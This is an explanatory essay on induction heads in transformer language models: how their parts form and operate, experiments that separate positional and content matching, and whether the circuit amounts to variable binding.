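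The random-token test also covers only a small part of what a head does. The essay suggests that some heads respond to richer features of ordinary text and fall back on induction when random tokens lack those features. One head in Olsson and colleagues' largest model passed the test but also tracked corresponding words across English, French and German. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models with more layers.

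### How the parts develop during training

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, read the mechanism directly from the weights of a small trained transformer. The model's input listed items with their labels and ended with one of the items, whose label the model had to predict. The paper shows the weights as tables of scores between tokens and between positions. In the first layer, the large entries were just off the diagonal of the position block, so each position attended to the one before. In the second layer, the large entries were on the diagonal of a token block, so each token matched its own record.

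They then proved that, in a simplified version of the model, every block of weights that compared or copied tokens remained a multiple of the identity throughout training. The training data had no preferred directions, so rotating all the item vectors together would produce equally likely data. The weights started at zero, and the average change to them must look the same after any such rotation. Only multiples of the identity have this property. In this setting, the circuit treats all items alike because the data are symmetric. Ordinary language lacks this symmetry, since some words are much more common than others and words differ in what can follow them.

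The proof reduced the whole model to 19 adjustable numbers, and only three of them became large. One controlled the positional step, one the match and one the final copying. When Muşat and colleagues fixed the other 16 at zero, the circuit still formed, slightly faster than before.

They also proved that the three parts emerge in the reverse of the order in which the finished circuit uses them. Copying comes first because an untrained attention head averages over the whole text, and that average already contains a little of the right label. Once copying works, matching begins to help, since the untrained first head leaves a faint trace of each item at its label's position. The positional step comes last and strengthens this trace. The total time for all three to emerge grows with the square of the number of examples in the text. This order is specific to a simplified model with three adjustable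 numbers, so language models may learn the parts in a different order.

In masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, the positional step can draw on the tokens on both sides of a gap. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) found that in small models of this type, some first-layer heads copied information from the token on the left and others from the token on the right, and second-layer heads used both. Removing one of the two first-layer heads shifted the prediction towards a token that fit the context on the other side.

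### A circuit taken apart and rebuilt

The most detailed separation of position from content comes from Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*. They trained a 127-million-parameter language model on 100 million words of English and examined how each part of its induction circuit worked. The model used rotary encoding, which has fast-turning and slow-turning pairs of entries.

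In the two main previous-token heads, the queries and keys were 97 to 98 per cent constant across tokens, so the heads could distinguish positions almost only by distance. The fast-turning pairs made the score highest one step back, and removing them lowered one head's attention to the previous token from 0.99 to 0.08. Keys vary in strength, so a strong key further back could still outscore a weak one at the previous token. The slow pairs prevented this by subtracting enough to make the scores at other distances negative, so that a stronger key there only lowered the score further. Without the slow pairs, attention to the previous token fell to 0.75.

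The four induction heads did the opposite, putting 84 to 88 per cent of their queries and keys on the slow pairs, where distance hardly affects the score, and only 2 to 3 per cent on the fast ones. When Fittschen and colleagues removed both previous-token heads, one induction head's attention to the right position fell from 0.70 to 0.01.

The constant signal came from the first layer's feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Changing the first layer in different ways affected the positional step and the match differently.

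| Change to the first layer | Previous-token head's score | Induction head's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Feed-forward output removed | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Feed-forward output replaced by its average | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Attention output removed | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The previous-token head attended perfectly when the only input it received from the feed-forward network was the average, which contains no information about which token is at a position. Removing the first layer's attention, which normally copies the current token into the residual stream, left the positional step intact but badly damaged the matching step. The experiment therefore separates the two steps causally, at least in this model.

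Fittschen and colleagues next gave the trained model a new tokenizer and new random token vectors, and trained it on another 30 million words. It reached a perplexity of 70.9, compared with 88.4 for a model that started from random weights. They then moved only the first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads into a random model. This reproduced 79 per cent of the advantage, whereas the first layer with six randomly chosen heads reproduced 37 per cent. The circuit was still useful without its original token vectors, but its weights could have adapted to the new ones during the extra training.

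A hand-built version avoids that problem. The researchers wrote the circuit into a model with random weights, using measurements such as the strength of the constant signal but copying no trained weights. Before any training, the model's four induction heads put between 0.74 and 0.81 of their attention on the right position when tested on random tokens. After training on 30 million words, its perplexity was 70.5, about the same as the model with the full set of trained weights. The positional step and the match can therefore work on token vectors that have no learned meaning.

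## Does the circuit treat every token alike?

The worked example of D A B C A gave every token its own dimension, so a token scored 8 against itself and 0 against all the others. Real heads have too few dimensions for this. Elhage and colleagues note that heads often have 64 or 128, while their models had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A head therefore has to compress the tokens, which makes some pairs easier to confuse than others.

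### The limit on exact matching

The score table for exact matching, aI + bJ, has a rank (number of linearly independent rows) higher than a real head can produce. A 64-dimensional head can reach a rank of at most 64, because each score is a sum of 64 products, so every row is a weighted sum of the same 64 lists of numbers.

For 50,000 tokens, aI + bJ has a rank of at least 49,999. Subtracting the row for "cat" from the row for "dog" leaves a in the "dog" column, −a in the "cat" column and zeros everywhere else. Subtracting the "cat" row from every other token's row gives 49,999 rows of this kind. Each has a non-zero entry in a column where all the others have zero, so none is a combination of the others.

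A head with D dimensions can treat at most D + 1 tokens exactly alike, so the limit for a 64-dimensional head is 65. In two dimensions, for example, the limit is three. If three tokens are represented by arrows 120 degrees apart, each scores 1 against itself and −0.5 against both of the others. Four arrows 90 degrees apart each score 0 against their neighbours and −1 against the arrow opposite, so the mismatches are no longer equal.

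### Why the lookup can still work

The rank limit rules out equal scores, but each token can still match itself better than it matches any other token. Suppose the head gives each token its own unit vector and uses it as both query and key. The score is then the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for a token with itself and less than 1 for two different tokens.

This holds even if all 50,000 arrows lie on one circle, although neighbouring tokens would score within about 8 billionths of a perfect match. A head with 64 dimensions has much more room. If the arrows point in random directions, two of them typically have a cosine of about 0.125 in magnitude, and a token's nearest neighbour in the vocabulary has a cosine of about 0.5. With a score scale of 10, one true match among 1,000 unrelated positions gets about 91 per cent of the weight.

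Trained vectors aren't random, because models tend to give related words similar ones. Suppose the cosine between "cat" and "cats" is 0.9, and the cosine between "cat" and "Paris" is 0. The text ends with "cat", and the table shows how a head with a score scale of 10 divides its weight among the continuations listed.

| Earlier in the text | Weight on "sat" | Weight on "ran" |
|---|---|---|
| "cat sat" and "cats ran" | 0.73 | 0.27 |
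| "cat sat" and "Paris ran" | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| "cat sat" once and "cats ran" three times | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The second text is a relabelling of the first, with "Paris" in place of "cats". The weights change, so the head fails the strict test, although "sat" gets the most weight both times. In the third text, the near matches together outweigh the exact one, so the head gives the most weight to the wrong token. A larger score scale reduces the problem. At a scale of 50, "sat" gets 98 per cent of the weight in the third text.

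The calculation also depends on the arrows having equal lengths. If the key for "cats" were twice as long, the query for "cat" would score 18 against it but only 10 against its own key.

### Is there room to copy a token?

Compression also affects what the heads copy. In the textbook account, the circuit has to copy A to B's position and later copy B to the end of the text, whatever A and B are. *How Do Induction Heads Actually Work in Transformers With Finite Capacity?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that this account is incomplete because each head can pass on far fewer dimensions than the residual stream has. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each head can pass on 64. In the two-layer model that the post tests, the numbers are 256 and 32.

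The author considered two ways the circuit might cope. In the first, B's position holds compressed copies of A and B in separate subspaces. An imprecise copy of A would do little harm and might help the head find approximate matches. But B has to pass through the induction head's narrow channel and stay precise enough for the model to distinguish it from every other token in the vocabulary.

In the second, the previous-token head subtracts A, so B's position holds B − A. The induction head copies this difference to the final position, which already contains A, and the sum is B. If A is (1, 0) and B is (0, 1), for example, the induction head copies (−1, 1), and adding (1, 0) gives (0, 1). This doesn't require separate subspaces, but A cancels only if both copies preserve it.

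To test these ideas, the author placed a random pair A B among random tokens and ended the text with A. The author measured induction as how much higher the log-odds of B were in this text than in the same text with everything except the final A shuffled. On this measure, a rise in probability from 0.01 per cent to 10 per cent is about 7. The author tried each of the first 10,000 tokens in the vocabulary as A and as B, with 256 texts per role.

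Induction was strong for almost all tokens, but much stronger for some than for others. The first hypothesis predicts more variation when a token is in the role of B, since losing detail there does more damage, but the variation was about the same in both roles. Tokens whose output vectors resembled B's also became more likely, by roughly half as much as B itself. The effect fell sharply from B to its nearest neighbour, then changed little out to the fifteenth. The author concluded that neither hypothesis explains the results well.

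The capacity argument alone doesn't refute the textbook account, because a compressed copy of B can still point more towards B than towards any other token. The experiments are better evidence against exact uniformity. In a circuit that passed the relabelling test, induction would be equally strong for every token on average, and every token absent from the text would get the same probability. But the experiments measured the output of one small model, so we can't tell how much of the unevenness came from the induction circuit rather than other parts.

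### Copying words and copying meanings

Larger models seem to have two kinds of induction head, only one of which copies token by token. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for both kinds in four language models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They took the idea from research on reading, in which psychologists distinguish a route that sounds out letters from one that goes directly to a word's meaning. One patient with damage to the sounding-out route read "canary" as "parrot".

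The researchers built texts in which a run of random tokens appeared twice. After the first run came a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which one tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They recorded a head's output just before the word was due to appear again, inserted it into a text whose first half contained different tokens, and measured whether "ax" became more likely one step later. A head that copies only the next token should not make the token after that more likely, so they took a rise to mean that the head might be carrying the whole word. To find token-level heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the effect on the next token.

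The token-level and concept-level heads overlapped little and attended to different places. The tokenizer splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". Before a repeat of the word, token-level heads attended to "window" and concept-level heads to "ane", where the model can have information about the whole word. Across all the heads of Llama-2-7b, the token-copying score correlated with attention to the next token (0.63), and the concept-copying score correlated with attention to the end of the word (0.44).

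Feucht and colleagues then gave the models lists of ten words, each followed by a second list to complete, such as the words' English translations. They disabled the highest-scoring heads, one kind at a time, by replacing their outputs with average values. The results for Llama-2-7b were as follows.

| Task | Token-level heads disabled | Concept-level heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
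| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Unaffected | Much worse |
| Copy English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |

English copying survived both changes because either route can do it. With 32 token-level heads disabled, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have copied exactly, turning "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b rewrote a loop in a short Python program as an equivalent one-line expression.

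The separation was less clean elsewhere. In Pythia-6.9b, disabling the token-level heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. The researchers had no good explanation, though they suggested that the two kinds of head may not have fully separated because Pythia had much less training than the other models. In OLMo-2-7b, disabling the concept-level heads damaged nonsense copying. The split was also weaker for single-token words, and some heads operated at both levels.

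Another experiment suggests that the concept-level heads carry meanings. Feucht and colleagues recorded the outputs of the top 80 of these heads while Llama-2-7b translated a word from Spanish to Italian, then inserted them into the model while it translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model tended to produce the Chinese translation of the Spanish word.

Token-level copying can pass the relabelling test because it depends only on which tokens the text repeats, but translation can't. If we swap the French words "chiens" (dogs) and "saumons" (salmon) in the input but leave the English words alone, the test requires the answer "dogs" to stay the same, while a good translator changes it to "salmon". This conflict disappears if the swap also exchanges "dogs" and "salmon". Concept-level copying could therefore work the same way for every concept, even though the links between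 words and concepts depend on the particular words.

Searches differ in a similar way. A search passes the test if it matches by identity but fails if it matches by similarity. The dual-route experiments don't establish which kind of matching the concept-level heads use. Random tokens preceded the word in the scoring texts, so even a concept-level head could have found its place by matching identical tokens.

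### Related words and partial repeats

Researchers have also applied the name "induction head" to heads that link different words. In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) searched a 1.8-billion-parameter model for heads that attend to one word and make a related word more likely. Such a head might attend to "pen" and raise the probability of "writing".

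The researchers first picked out cases in which a head attended to one word of a pair at least 2.2 times as strongly as to anything else. They then added up how much the head raised the probabilities of tokens already in the text, and calculated the share of this total that went to the other word of the pair. For verbs and their subjects or objects, the share reached nearly 0.3 in the strongest heads. When they replaced the related word with an arbitrary one, the share stayed below 0.1.

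A head is content-specific if it relies on a link stored in training, such as one from "pen" to "writing". Ren and colleagues tested relations such as "used for" and "part of" after replacing the names of things with capital letters. A letter has no stored link to the thing it replaces, so the head had to get the relation from the surrounding words. This makes a general procedure more plausible for those relations, but to confirm it, the researchers would have had to swap the letters and check that the head's output changed in the same way.

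An induction head can also give weight to partial matches without using any resemblance between words. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) studies sequences in which the next token depends on the last k tokens. Language researchers model this dependence with n-grams, or runs of n tokens. In the paper's construction, k heads in the first layer each copy the token from a different number of places back. The second layer then compares, place by place, the last k tokens with the k tokens before each earlier position. Each match multiplies the earlier position's weight by a fixed factor.

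For example, take k = 2, let each agreement multiply the weight by e² (about 7.4), and let the text end with "the cat".

| Earlier phrase | Agreements | Unnormalised weight | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the cat sat" | 2 | 54.6 | 0.79 |
| "a cat ran" | 1 | 7.4 | 0.11 |
| "the dog barked" | 1 | 7.4 | 0.11 |

The head still gives some weight to "ran" and "barked", which helps when exact repeats are too rare for reliable prediction. A stronger multiplier brings the head closer to counting only exact matches.

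These partial matches pass the relabelling test. The part of the score table that compares each pair of places is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the head only counts how many tokens are the same. Replacing "cat" with "seven" throughout would leave all three weights unchanged. The "cat" and "cats" example failed because its partial match depended on which two words the head compared.

D'Angelo and colleagues also found the predicted attention patterns in trained transformers. However, their synthetic sequences lacked the similarities between words found in ordinary language, so nothing in training favored partial matches between tokens.

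### One rule or many stored pairs?

The identity matrix describes what a uniform head does, but training might reach the same result by learning to match "cat" with "cat", then "dog" with "dog", and so on through the vocabulary. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, describe the weights in this way. They treat each weight matrix as an associative memory, a sum with one term for each pair of vectors that the matrix links. Leaving out a fixed scrambling of the vectors by the first head, the part that matches tokens is

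W = sum of w(k) w(k)ᵀ over all tokens k in a set Q

where w(k) is the vector for token k. Each term is a grid of numbers made by multiplying every entry of the vector by every other. If the vectors are nearly perpendicular, a token in Q scores about 1 against itself and about 0 against the rest, while a token outside Q scores about 0 against everything.

Their experiment supports reading this sum as a table. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences drawn from a set of 65 characters, with the letter statistics of Shakespeare. In each sequence, however, a few "trigger" characters were always followed by outputs chosen for that sequence. When the triggers were the same throughout training, the model predicted the outputs with over 99 per cent accuracy, but its induction head responded only to those triggers. When the triggers varied between sequences, accuracy was 95 per cent and the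 head responded to every repeated character.

The first model therefore behaved like a lookup table with most of its entries missing. It would fail Marcus's requirement that a rule extend to new items, even though it had the same architecture as the second model. Limited capacity can't explain the difference, because the vectors in the main experiments had 128 dimensions, enough for 65 characters. Learning was also slower with varying triggers, and Bietti and colleagues suggest this was because the model had more pairs to store.

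Copying also depended on the training data. Models trained on outputs that followed the usual letter statistics were less accurate on unusual outputs, whereas training on evenly distributed outputs worked well for usual and unusual outputs alike.

However, a sum with one term per token can also be a way of writing a single rule. If the vectors are perpendicular, have length 1 and span all the dimensions, the terms add up to the identity matrix. With the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, the two grids add up to

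| | |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 |

The perpendicular vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) give the same matrix, so the trained weights don't show which pair of tokens training used. The matrix matches any vector with itself, including vectors absent from training.

The positional step is an even simpler case. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) writes it as a sum that links each token's vector to the same code for "one position back". Since every term contains that code, the expression reduces to a single pair of vectors, the code and the sum of the token vectors.

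Whether the matching step uses a table or a rule depends on how many tokens the head has to store and how many dimensions it has to store them in. In D dimensions, two random vectors of length 1 have a squared dot product of 1/D on average. If Q is the set of stored tokens, a token outside Q scores about |Q|/D against itself, because each stored token contributes about 1/D. A token in Q also has its own term, which contributes 1, so it scores about 1 + (|Q| − 1)/D.

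| Stored tokens | Dimensions | Score of a stored token against itself | Score of a new token against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| 65 | 128 | 1.50 | 0.51 |
| 50,000 | 64 | 782.2 | 781.3 |

The matrix is a table when it stores two tokens, but with 50,000 tokens in 64 dimensions, the terms overlap so much that a new token matches itself almost as well as a stored token does, and the matrix is close to 781 times the identity. The rank limit therefore hinders the table as well as exact matching, because the head has too few dimensions to keep 50,000 separate entries, and whatever it learns about one token affects how it treats others.

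Elhage and colleagues observed a side effect of this sharing in one-layer models. A head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at" must also make "keep … in bay" more likely. They compared one-layer models to look-up tables of such patterns, and two-layer models with induction heads to a program running an algorithm.

The theorem from Muşat and colleagues describes the extreme case, in which the circuit applies one rule to every token. Because their data had no preferred directions, three adjustable numbers were enough for the whole circuit, too few to store a list of tokens. The hand-built circuit that Fittschen and colleagues tested is also evidence for a rule, since it worked on token vectors with no learned meaning.

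Ordinary training falls somewhere between this case and the fixed triggers. The calculation for 50,000 tokens assumes that the vectors point in random directions and that all the terms are equally strong. If a group of rare tokens has directions largely to itself, common tokens contribute little to those directions and the rare ones may match poorly. If common tokens have stronger terms, the directions they share will count for more. Both effects would make induction uneven without restricting it to a fixed list. The Alignment Forum experiment found roughly this pattern, with strong induction for nearly all of the 10,000 tokens but large differences among them. The numbering of those tokens matters, though, because many tokenizers give common tokens the lowest numbers, so the results may be weak evidence about rare ones.

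## Does the induction circuit use a variable?

A trained induction circuit applies nearly the same procedure to every token. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) argues that part of the circuit resembles a variable because of this uniformity and because the circuit stores a token for later use.

### The argument and its hedges

They consider a text of the form A B … A. When the model reads B, the previous-token head writes A into one subspace of the residual stream at B's position, and they call this the previous_token subspace. They make four claims about it:

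- The head writes A there whatever token A is, so the circuit is non-content-specific in Shea's sense.
- The subspace works "rather like a variable in a classical symbolic program", since a head in the next layer accesses the value it holds.
- The arrangement is "somewhat analogous" to indirect addressing, the mechanism that they say enables variable binding in classical systems.
- The circuit separates storage from use, which they regard as crucial to computation over bound variables.

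They hedge their comparisons to a variable and to indirect addressing, but not their claims about content-independence and storage. They don't say outright that the subspace is a variable.

In their later *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner keep the comparison with a variable almost word for word but leave out Shea's label, indirect addressing, and the point about storage and use. They don't explain the omissions, which may have been made only to save space. In the later *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, Millière, writing alone, says that induction heads implement a capacity for variable binding but calls this binding "fuzzy".

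In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner base the case for variable binding on circuits other than the induction circuit. Their main example comes from *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, in which Wu et al. trained a transformer to follow chains of variable assignments.

### From uniformity to a variable

Even if the induction circuit's operation is content-independent, the circuit may not use a variable. On Shea's account, a thinker can apply one general procedure to sparrows, flying and Abe without representing anything that could stand for other items.

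Content-independent operation doesn't show that a circuit uses a variable, even if the circuit also stores items and uses them later. Shea's game-playing memory does both, but his reasons for calling it content-independent don't involve variables.

Millière and Buckner describe a stricter standard for inference, which they take from Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum. Besides content-independence, it requires representations with language-like parts and a logical rule that tends to preserve truth. The induction rule isn't such a rule, because "sat" following "cat" once doesn't imply that it will do so again.

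One of the 2024 examples also weakens the claim of content-independence. Millière and Buckner write that an induction head attends to whichever earlier token is most similar to the current one. They say that after "the cat sat on the mat. The dog", the head can treat "dog" as a signal to repeat the earlier sequence. Such a head would rely on a learned resemblance between dogs and cats, and would probably not respond the same way to "seven".

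Matching similar tokens may be good for prediction, but it is a poor way to look up a variable. If a program looked up x and got the value of y because the two names were similar, that would be a bug. The comparison with a variable therefore works better for heads that match only identical tokens.

### Is there a pointer?

Indirect addressing requires a stored pointer, and the standard induction circuit doesn't have one. In the text D A B C A, the record at position 3 stores the fact that the previous token was A. No pointer to B is necessary, because B is at the same position as the record. The record works like the name "Baptiste" in the staff directory, which is in the same row as the extension number.

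The attention weights exist only while the head is working. The head doesn't write them into the residual stream, so no later operation can fetch, change or follow them again. One could still call them a pointer, like the match location that a network router uses to find the right port, and this supports the word "somewhat" in "somewhat analogous".

The comparison fits much better with the other mechanism that Olsson and colleagues found in GPT-2. In that mechanism, the first head copies a code for the position of the earlier A, and the second head uses this code to find B, so the model does store a representation of where to look. But Millière and Buckner describe the previous-token mechanism.

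### Two candidates for the variable

The circuit's procedure can be written as a short program:

for every position j: previous(j) = token(j − 1)

at the current position i: find a j where previous(j) = token(i), and output token(j)

Millière and Buckner identify the variable with previous(j), the field that records the preceding token. On this record reading, the field at B's position has the value A. But we can also describe the program by what it achieves, which is to look up A and return B. On this name reading, the variable is A and its value is B, just as a program might look up the variable x and return its value, 7.

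The two readings describe the same stored information in D A B C A:

| Position | Token | Record reading | Name reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | The field holds D | D has the value A |
| 3 | B | The field holds A | A has the value B |
| 4 | C | The field holds B | B has the value C |
| 5 | A | The field holds C | C has the value A |

They give different verdicts on the five requirements for variables:

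| Requirement | Record reading: the field holds A | Name reading: A has the value B |
|---|---|---|
| Same procedure for all items | Approximately | Approximately |
| Cue independent of the value | Yes, by fixed wiring | Yes, the cue is A |
| Reassignment | No | Partly |
| Same value in two variables | Stored separately, but the head can't choose between them | Yes |
| Available to further operations | Yes, for matching | Yes |

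Both readings depend equally on how evenly the circuit treats tokens. Strong but uneven induction satisfies the requirement of a uniform procedure only approximately.

On the record reading, the induction head's key matrix reads the same subspace at every position, whatever token is there. This is a fixed connection, like the one in Marcus's simplest network. The head then uses the field's value to find a position, as a clerk might look for the row whose name column contains "Baptiste". On the name reading, A retrieves whatever came after it, so the same cue would have returned D if D had followed A instead of B.

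Reassignment is the hardest requirement for the record reading to meet. The previous-token head writes each field once, and nothing in the circuit overwrites it. Treating all the fields as a single variable, "the previous token", that takes a new value at each step doesn't solve this. A reassigned variable's old values must stop affecting the result, and the induction circuit works only if they continue to affect it. At the final A, the latest value is C, but the answer depends on a value from two steps earlier.

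A defender of the view that the circuit uses a variable could point out that some programming languages never allow a variable to change once it has a value, and that x in algebra keeps one value throughout a calculation. By that standard, a field that the model fills afresh for each text could count as a variable, though not the kind that can be updated, as a record of where a driver has parked would need to be.

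The two readings also differ on the requirement about equal values. On the name reading, if the text contains A X and later B X, then A and B both have the value X. Each name still leads to its own copy of X, so if the text later pairs B with Y, looking up A still gives X. On the record reading, two variables have the same value when A has occurred twice, because two fields then hold A. The model stores these fields at separate positions, but the induction head matches both and cannot select only one.

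On both readings, further operations can use the result. Later layers can read anything the heads add to the residual stream. Also, once the model has produced B, B becomes the current token and the next cue, so the circuit can then return C.

The name reading is the stronger one, but it also has a problem. A programming language distinguishes an instruction such as "x = 7" from text that merely has "x" next to "7". The induction circuit records every adjacent pair in the same way. In "the cat sat on the mat", it gives "on" the value "the", although the sentence doesn't assign it one.

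### When a name has had two values

Millière and Buckner describe a text in which A has occurred once before. The comparison with a variable is harder to maintain when A has occurred twice, followed by a different token each time.

Take the text A B D A C D A. If each pair is an assignment, A first has the value B and then the value C. An ordinary variable would now return C. In the induction circuit, however, the fields at B's position and C's position both hold A. With a score of 8 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, the weight on each match is

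e^8 / (2e^8 + 5) ≈ 0.4996

The head's output is therefore half B and half C. The new value hasn't replaced the old one.

A preference for recent tokens can break the tie. If the later match scores higher by ln 3, or about 1.1, the softmax turns this difference into a ratio of 3 to 1:

weight on C = 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75

weight on B = 1 / (3 + 1) = 0.25

The model's prediction can favor C more strongly than these weights do. Suppose the head adds 10 times each weight to the score of the corresponding token. C then gains 7.5 and B gains 2.5, and the model's final softmax turns the gap of 5 into odds of about 148 to 1 for C. A modest recency bonus can therefore approximate reassignment, though without one B and C remain tied however strongly the head copies.

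The bonus fails if the old value occurred often enough. After ten occurrences of A B and one recent A C, a bonus of ln 3 gives C a weight of 3/13, or 0.23. With the same copying strength, the final odds are more than 200 to 1 for B. A variable keeps only the last value assigned to it, so if a program sets x to 3 ten times and then to 5 once, x is 5.

A larger bonus solves that problem but makes it harder to attend to distant matches. Suppose a match adds 20 to the score and each step back subtracts 1. If the latest match is 15 tokens back and an older one is 20 tokens back, the latest gets 98 per cent of the weight. But if the latest match is 25 tokens back, it gets less than 1 per cent, because nearby tokens that don't match score higher.

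A model can extend this limit with larger scores and more precise numbers. Urrutia and colleagues proved that one head can combine matching with a slight preference for recent positions to return the latest match. So the textbook induction circuit fails to reassign, but transformers in general can avoid this failure. It is less clear how trained heads behave. Bento found that strong induction heads have relatively small positional terms, which suggests a weak preference for recent matches, but the measure wasn't designed to test this.

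### When a mixture is the right answer

A mixture isn't always an error, because a language model's task is to predict the next token. If a story contains "the cat sat" and then "the cat ran", the next "the cat" might continue either way, since the second sentence doesn't cancel the first.

If B and C are equally likely to follow A in a text, behaving like an ordinary variable would make a model's predictions worse. Training usually measures error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A model that gives B and C a probability of 0.5 each has an average error of 0.69, compared with 2.31 for a model that always gives the latest continuation 0.99 and the other 0.01.

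In other texts, the mixture is a mistake. If an office notice lists Baptiste's extension as 305 and a later notice lists it as 412, a caller needs the second number. The induction circuit has the same information in both cases, which is which tokens followed which. Another part of the model would have to detect that the second notice replaces the first.

The reply therefore defends the circuit as a predictor. One could extend it by treating a set of next-token probabilities as A's single value, but each new occurrence of A would then adjust a running estimate that earlier occurrences still influence. That is useful for statistics, but it isn't the reassignment that Marcus wanted registers to explain.

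### Klein's argument about format

The philosopher Colin Klein doubts that transformers use the structured representations that human language depends on. In *What do Language Models Model?* (2025), he argues that transformers support at best a linear format. He has archived the paper as a draft he isn't entirely happy with, but he stands by its general argument.

A format, in his sense, is a way of organising data, whatever the data represent. We identify it by what operations can do to it and what stays the same when they do. He sorts formats into three families:

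| Family | What it guarantees | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sublinear | No order among the items | A set, a table of keys and values |
| Linear | A complete order | A list |
| Supralinear | More structure than a single order | A tree, a graph |

Drawing on cognitive science, Klein assumes that human language processing needs supralinear formats. For example, a sentence has phrases within phrases, which a plain list of words doesn't capture. He then looks for properties that a transformer preserves no matter how it is trained.

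Klein begins with transformers in which every position can attend to every other. If we reorder their input vectors, the output vectors are reordered in the same way but otherwise unchanged. The relabelling test instead changes the tokens' names and leaves their positions alone. Without information about position, such a model would continue "fish eat cats and" with the same word as "cats eat fish and". Engineers avoid this by adding a position code to each token, but Klein takes this property to show that the underlying format is an unordered collection, like a bag of Scrabble tiles.

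Most language models also have a mask that prevents a position from attending to later ones. The model therefore computes the same thing for "When lions eat humans" whether or not the text continues with "they get a bad". Klein calls this substring invariance. It gives the positions an order, so the format is at least linear, but he argues that it also obstructs any richer format. In "To fish, you need a rod" and "To fish, you are a giant", only the later words show whether "fish" is a verb or a noun, and the model can't use them to revise what it stored at "fish".

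Klein admits that this argument isn't conclusive, because a later position could hold a description of the whole structure so far, including the corrected role of "fish". But he sees no obvious mechanism for this, since every position would have to support arbitrarily complex structures.

Even if Klein is right, the induction circuit could use variables. He classes a table of keys and values as sublinear, and a symbol table is such a table because it pairs names with values. A system could therefore look up variables without the structure he thinks transformers lack. His argument counts more against the larger claim that transformers implement a classical architecture, because Fodor and Pylyshyn require such an architecture to have complex representations with parts.

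The induction circuit also gives some reason to doubt Klein's conclusion. The vector at B's position holds B and the record of A in different subspaces, and the induction head matches the record of A and copies B. Klein counts an object as potentially supralinear if its parts allow different operations. His two properties concern relations between positions, so they don't rule out structure within the vector at one position. Still, a vector with two fields has much less structure than a parse tree, and Klein could reasonably describe the result as a list of small records.

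Substring invariance explains why reassignment is difficult. Information never flows from later positions to earlier ones, so when the model processes the second pair, A C, it can't erase the record of A at B's position. The old value stays in memory for the rest of the text. Any reassignment has to happen when the value is looked up, through a head that attends more to the later record or through a later position that stores a corrected value.

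### Binding by degrees

Millière accepts that transformers bind variables but denies that they do it in the classical way. In a conventional computer, changing what one memory slot holds doesn't affect how the program finds another. In *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, he says the subspaces of a transformer aren't always equivalent to such slots. A role can therefore be more or less independent of its filler, the item that occupies it.

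If the cue is only partly independent of the value, an induction head could retrieve some values more easily than others. Suppose the subspace for the previous token overlaps slightly with the subspace for the current one, so that the key is A + 0.1B at B's position and A + 0.1C at C's, instead of A at both. Let all the token vectors have length 1, and let A have a cosine of 0.8 with B and 0 with C. If the text contains both A B and A C, a query for A scores 1.08 at B's position and 1.00 at C's. With a score scale of 10, B gets 69 per cent of the weight and C gets 31 per cent, although A came before both.

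The Australian National University's abstract for a talk by Millière presents fuzzy binding as a way out of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, in which a neural network either lacks structure or merely implements a classical system. Millière argues that attention lets a network combine vectors into representations with real parts, using operations that don't depend on content, without joining discrete symbols as a classical system does. He also thinks that such a system is an increasingly plausible model of human cognition. In his paper, he notes that people and language models both reason more accurately about familiar and plausible material. This similarity in their answers could have causes other than how they bind variables.

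*Attention as Binding* (2025) develops a related view using vector-symbolic architectures, which represent roles and fillers as vectors and bind them by arithmetic. It treats attention as a soft version of this binding and uses the comparison to explain why models sometimes confuse variables or answer logically related prompts inconsistently. Its proposed remedies include special heads for binding and unbinding, and training that keeps roles and fillers apart. These remedies would be unnecessary if ordinary attention already separated the two fully.

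Graded binding fits the evidence of uneven copying and imperfect matching better than an all-or-nothing account does, but it could include too much. Millière warns that the language of thought hypothesis becomes trivial if any representation with parts counts as evidence for it, and the same warning applies to graded binding. For example, the memory in Nagle and colleagues' model of a jay links trays to food and blends the answers when a tray resembles two others. If every such association is a variable binding to some degree, we learn little about the induction circuit by calling it a variable binding.

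The idea would be more informative if the degree could be measured, and Millière and Buckner describe a suitable method. In an interchange intervention, researchers run a network on one input, copy part of its internal activity, and insert it while the network processes another input. They make the corresponding change in a simple program and check whether the network and the program give the same output. The proportion of matching outputs measures how closely the network follows the program.

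In the induction circuit, researchers could change which cue finds B's position by replacing the record of A there with a record of E, a token that appears nowhere else in the text. According to the two-line program, a final E should then lead to B, and a final A no longer should. Researchers could also change what the cue returns by leaving the record alone and replacing the copy of B that the induction head reads with a copy of F. A final A should then lead to F.

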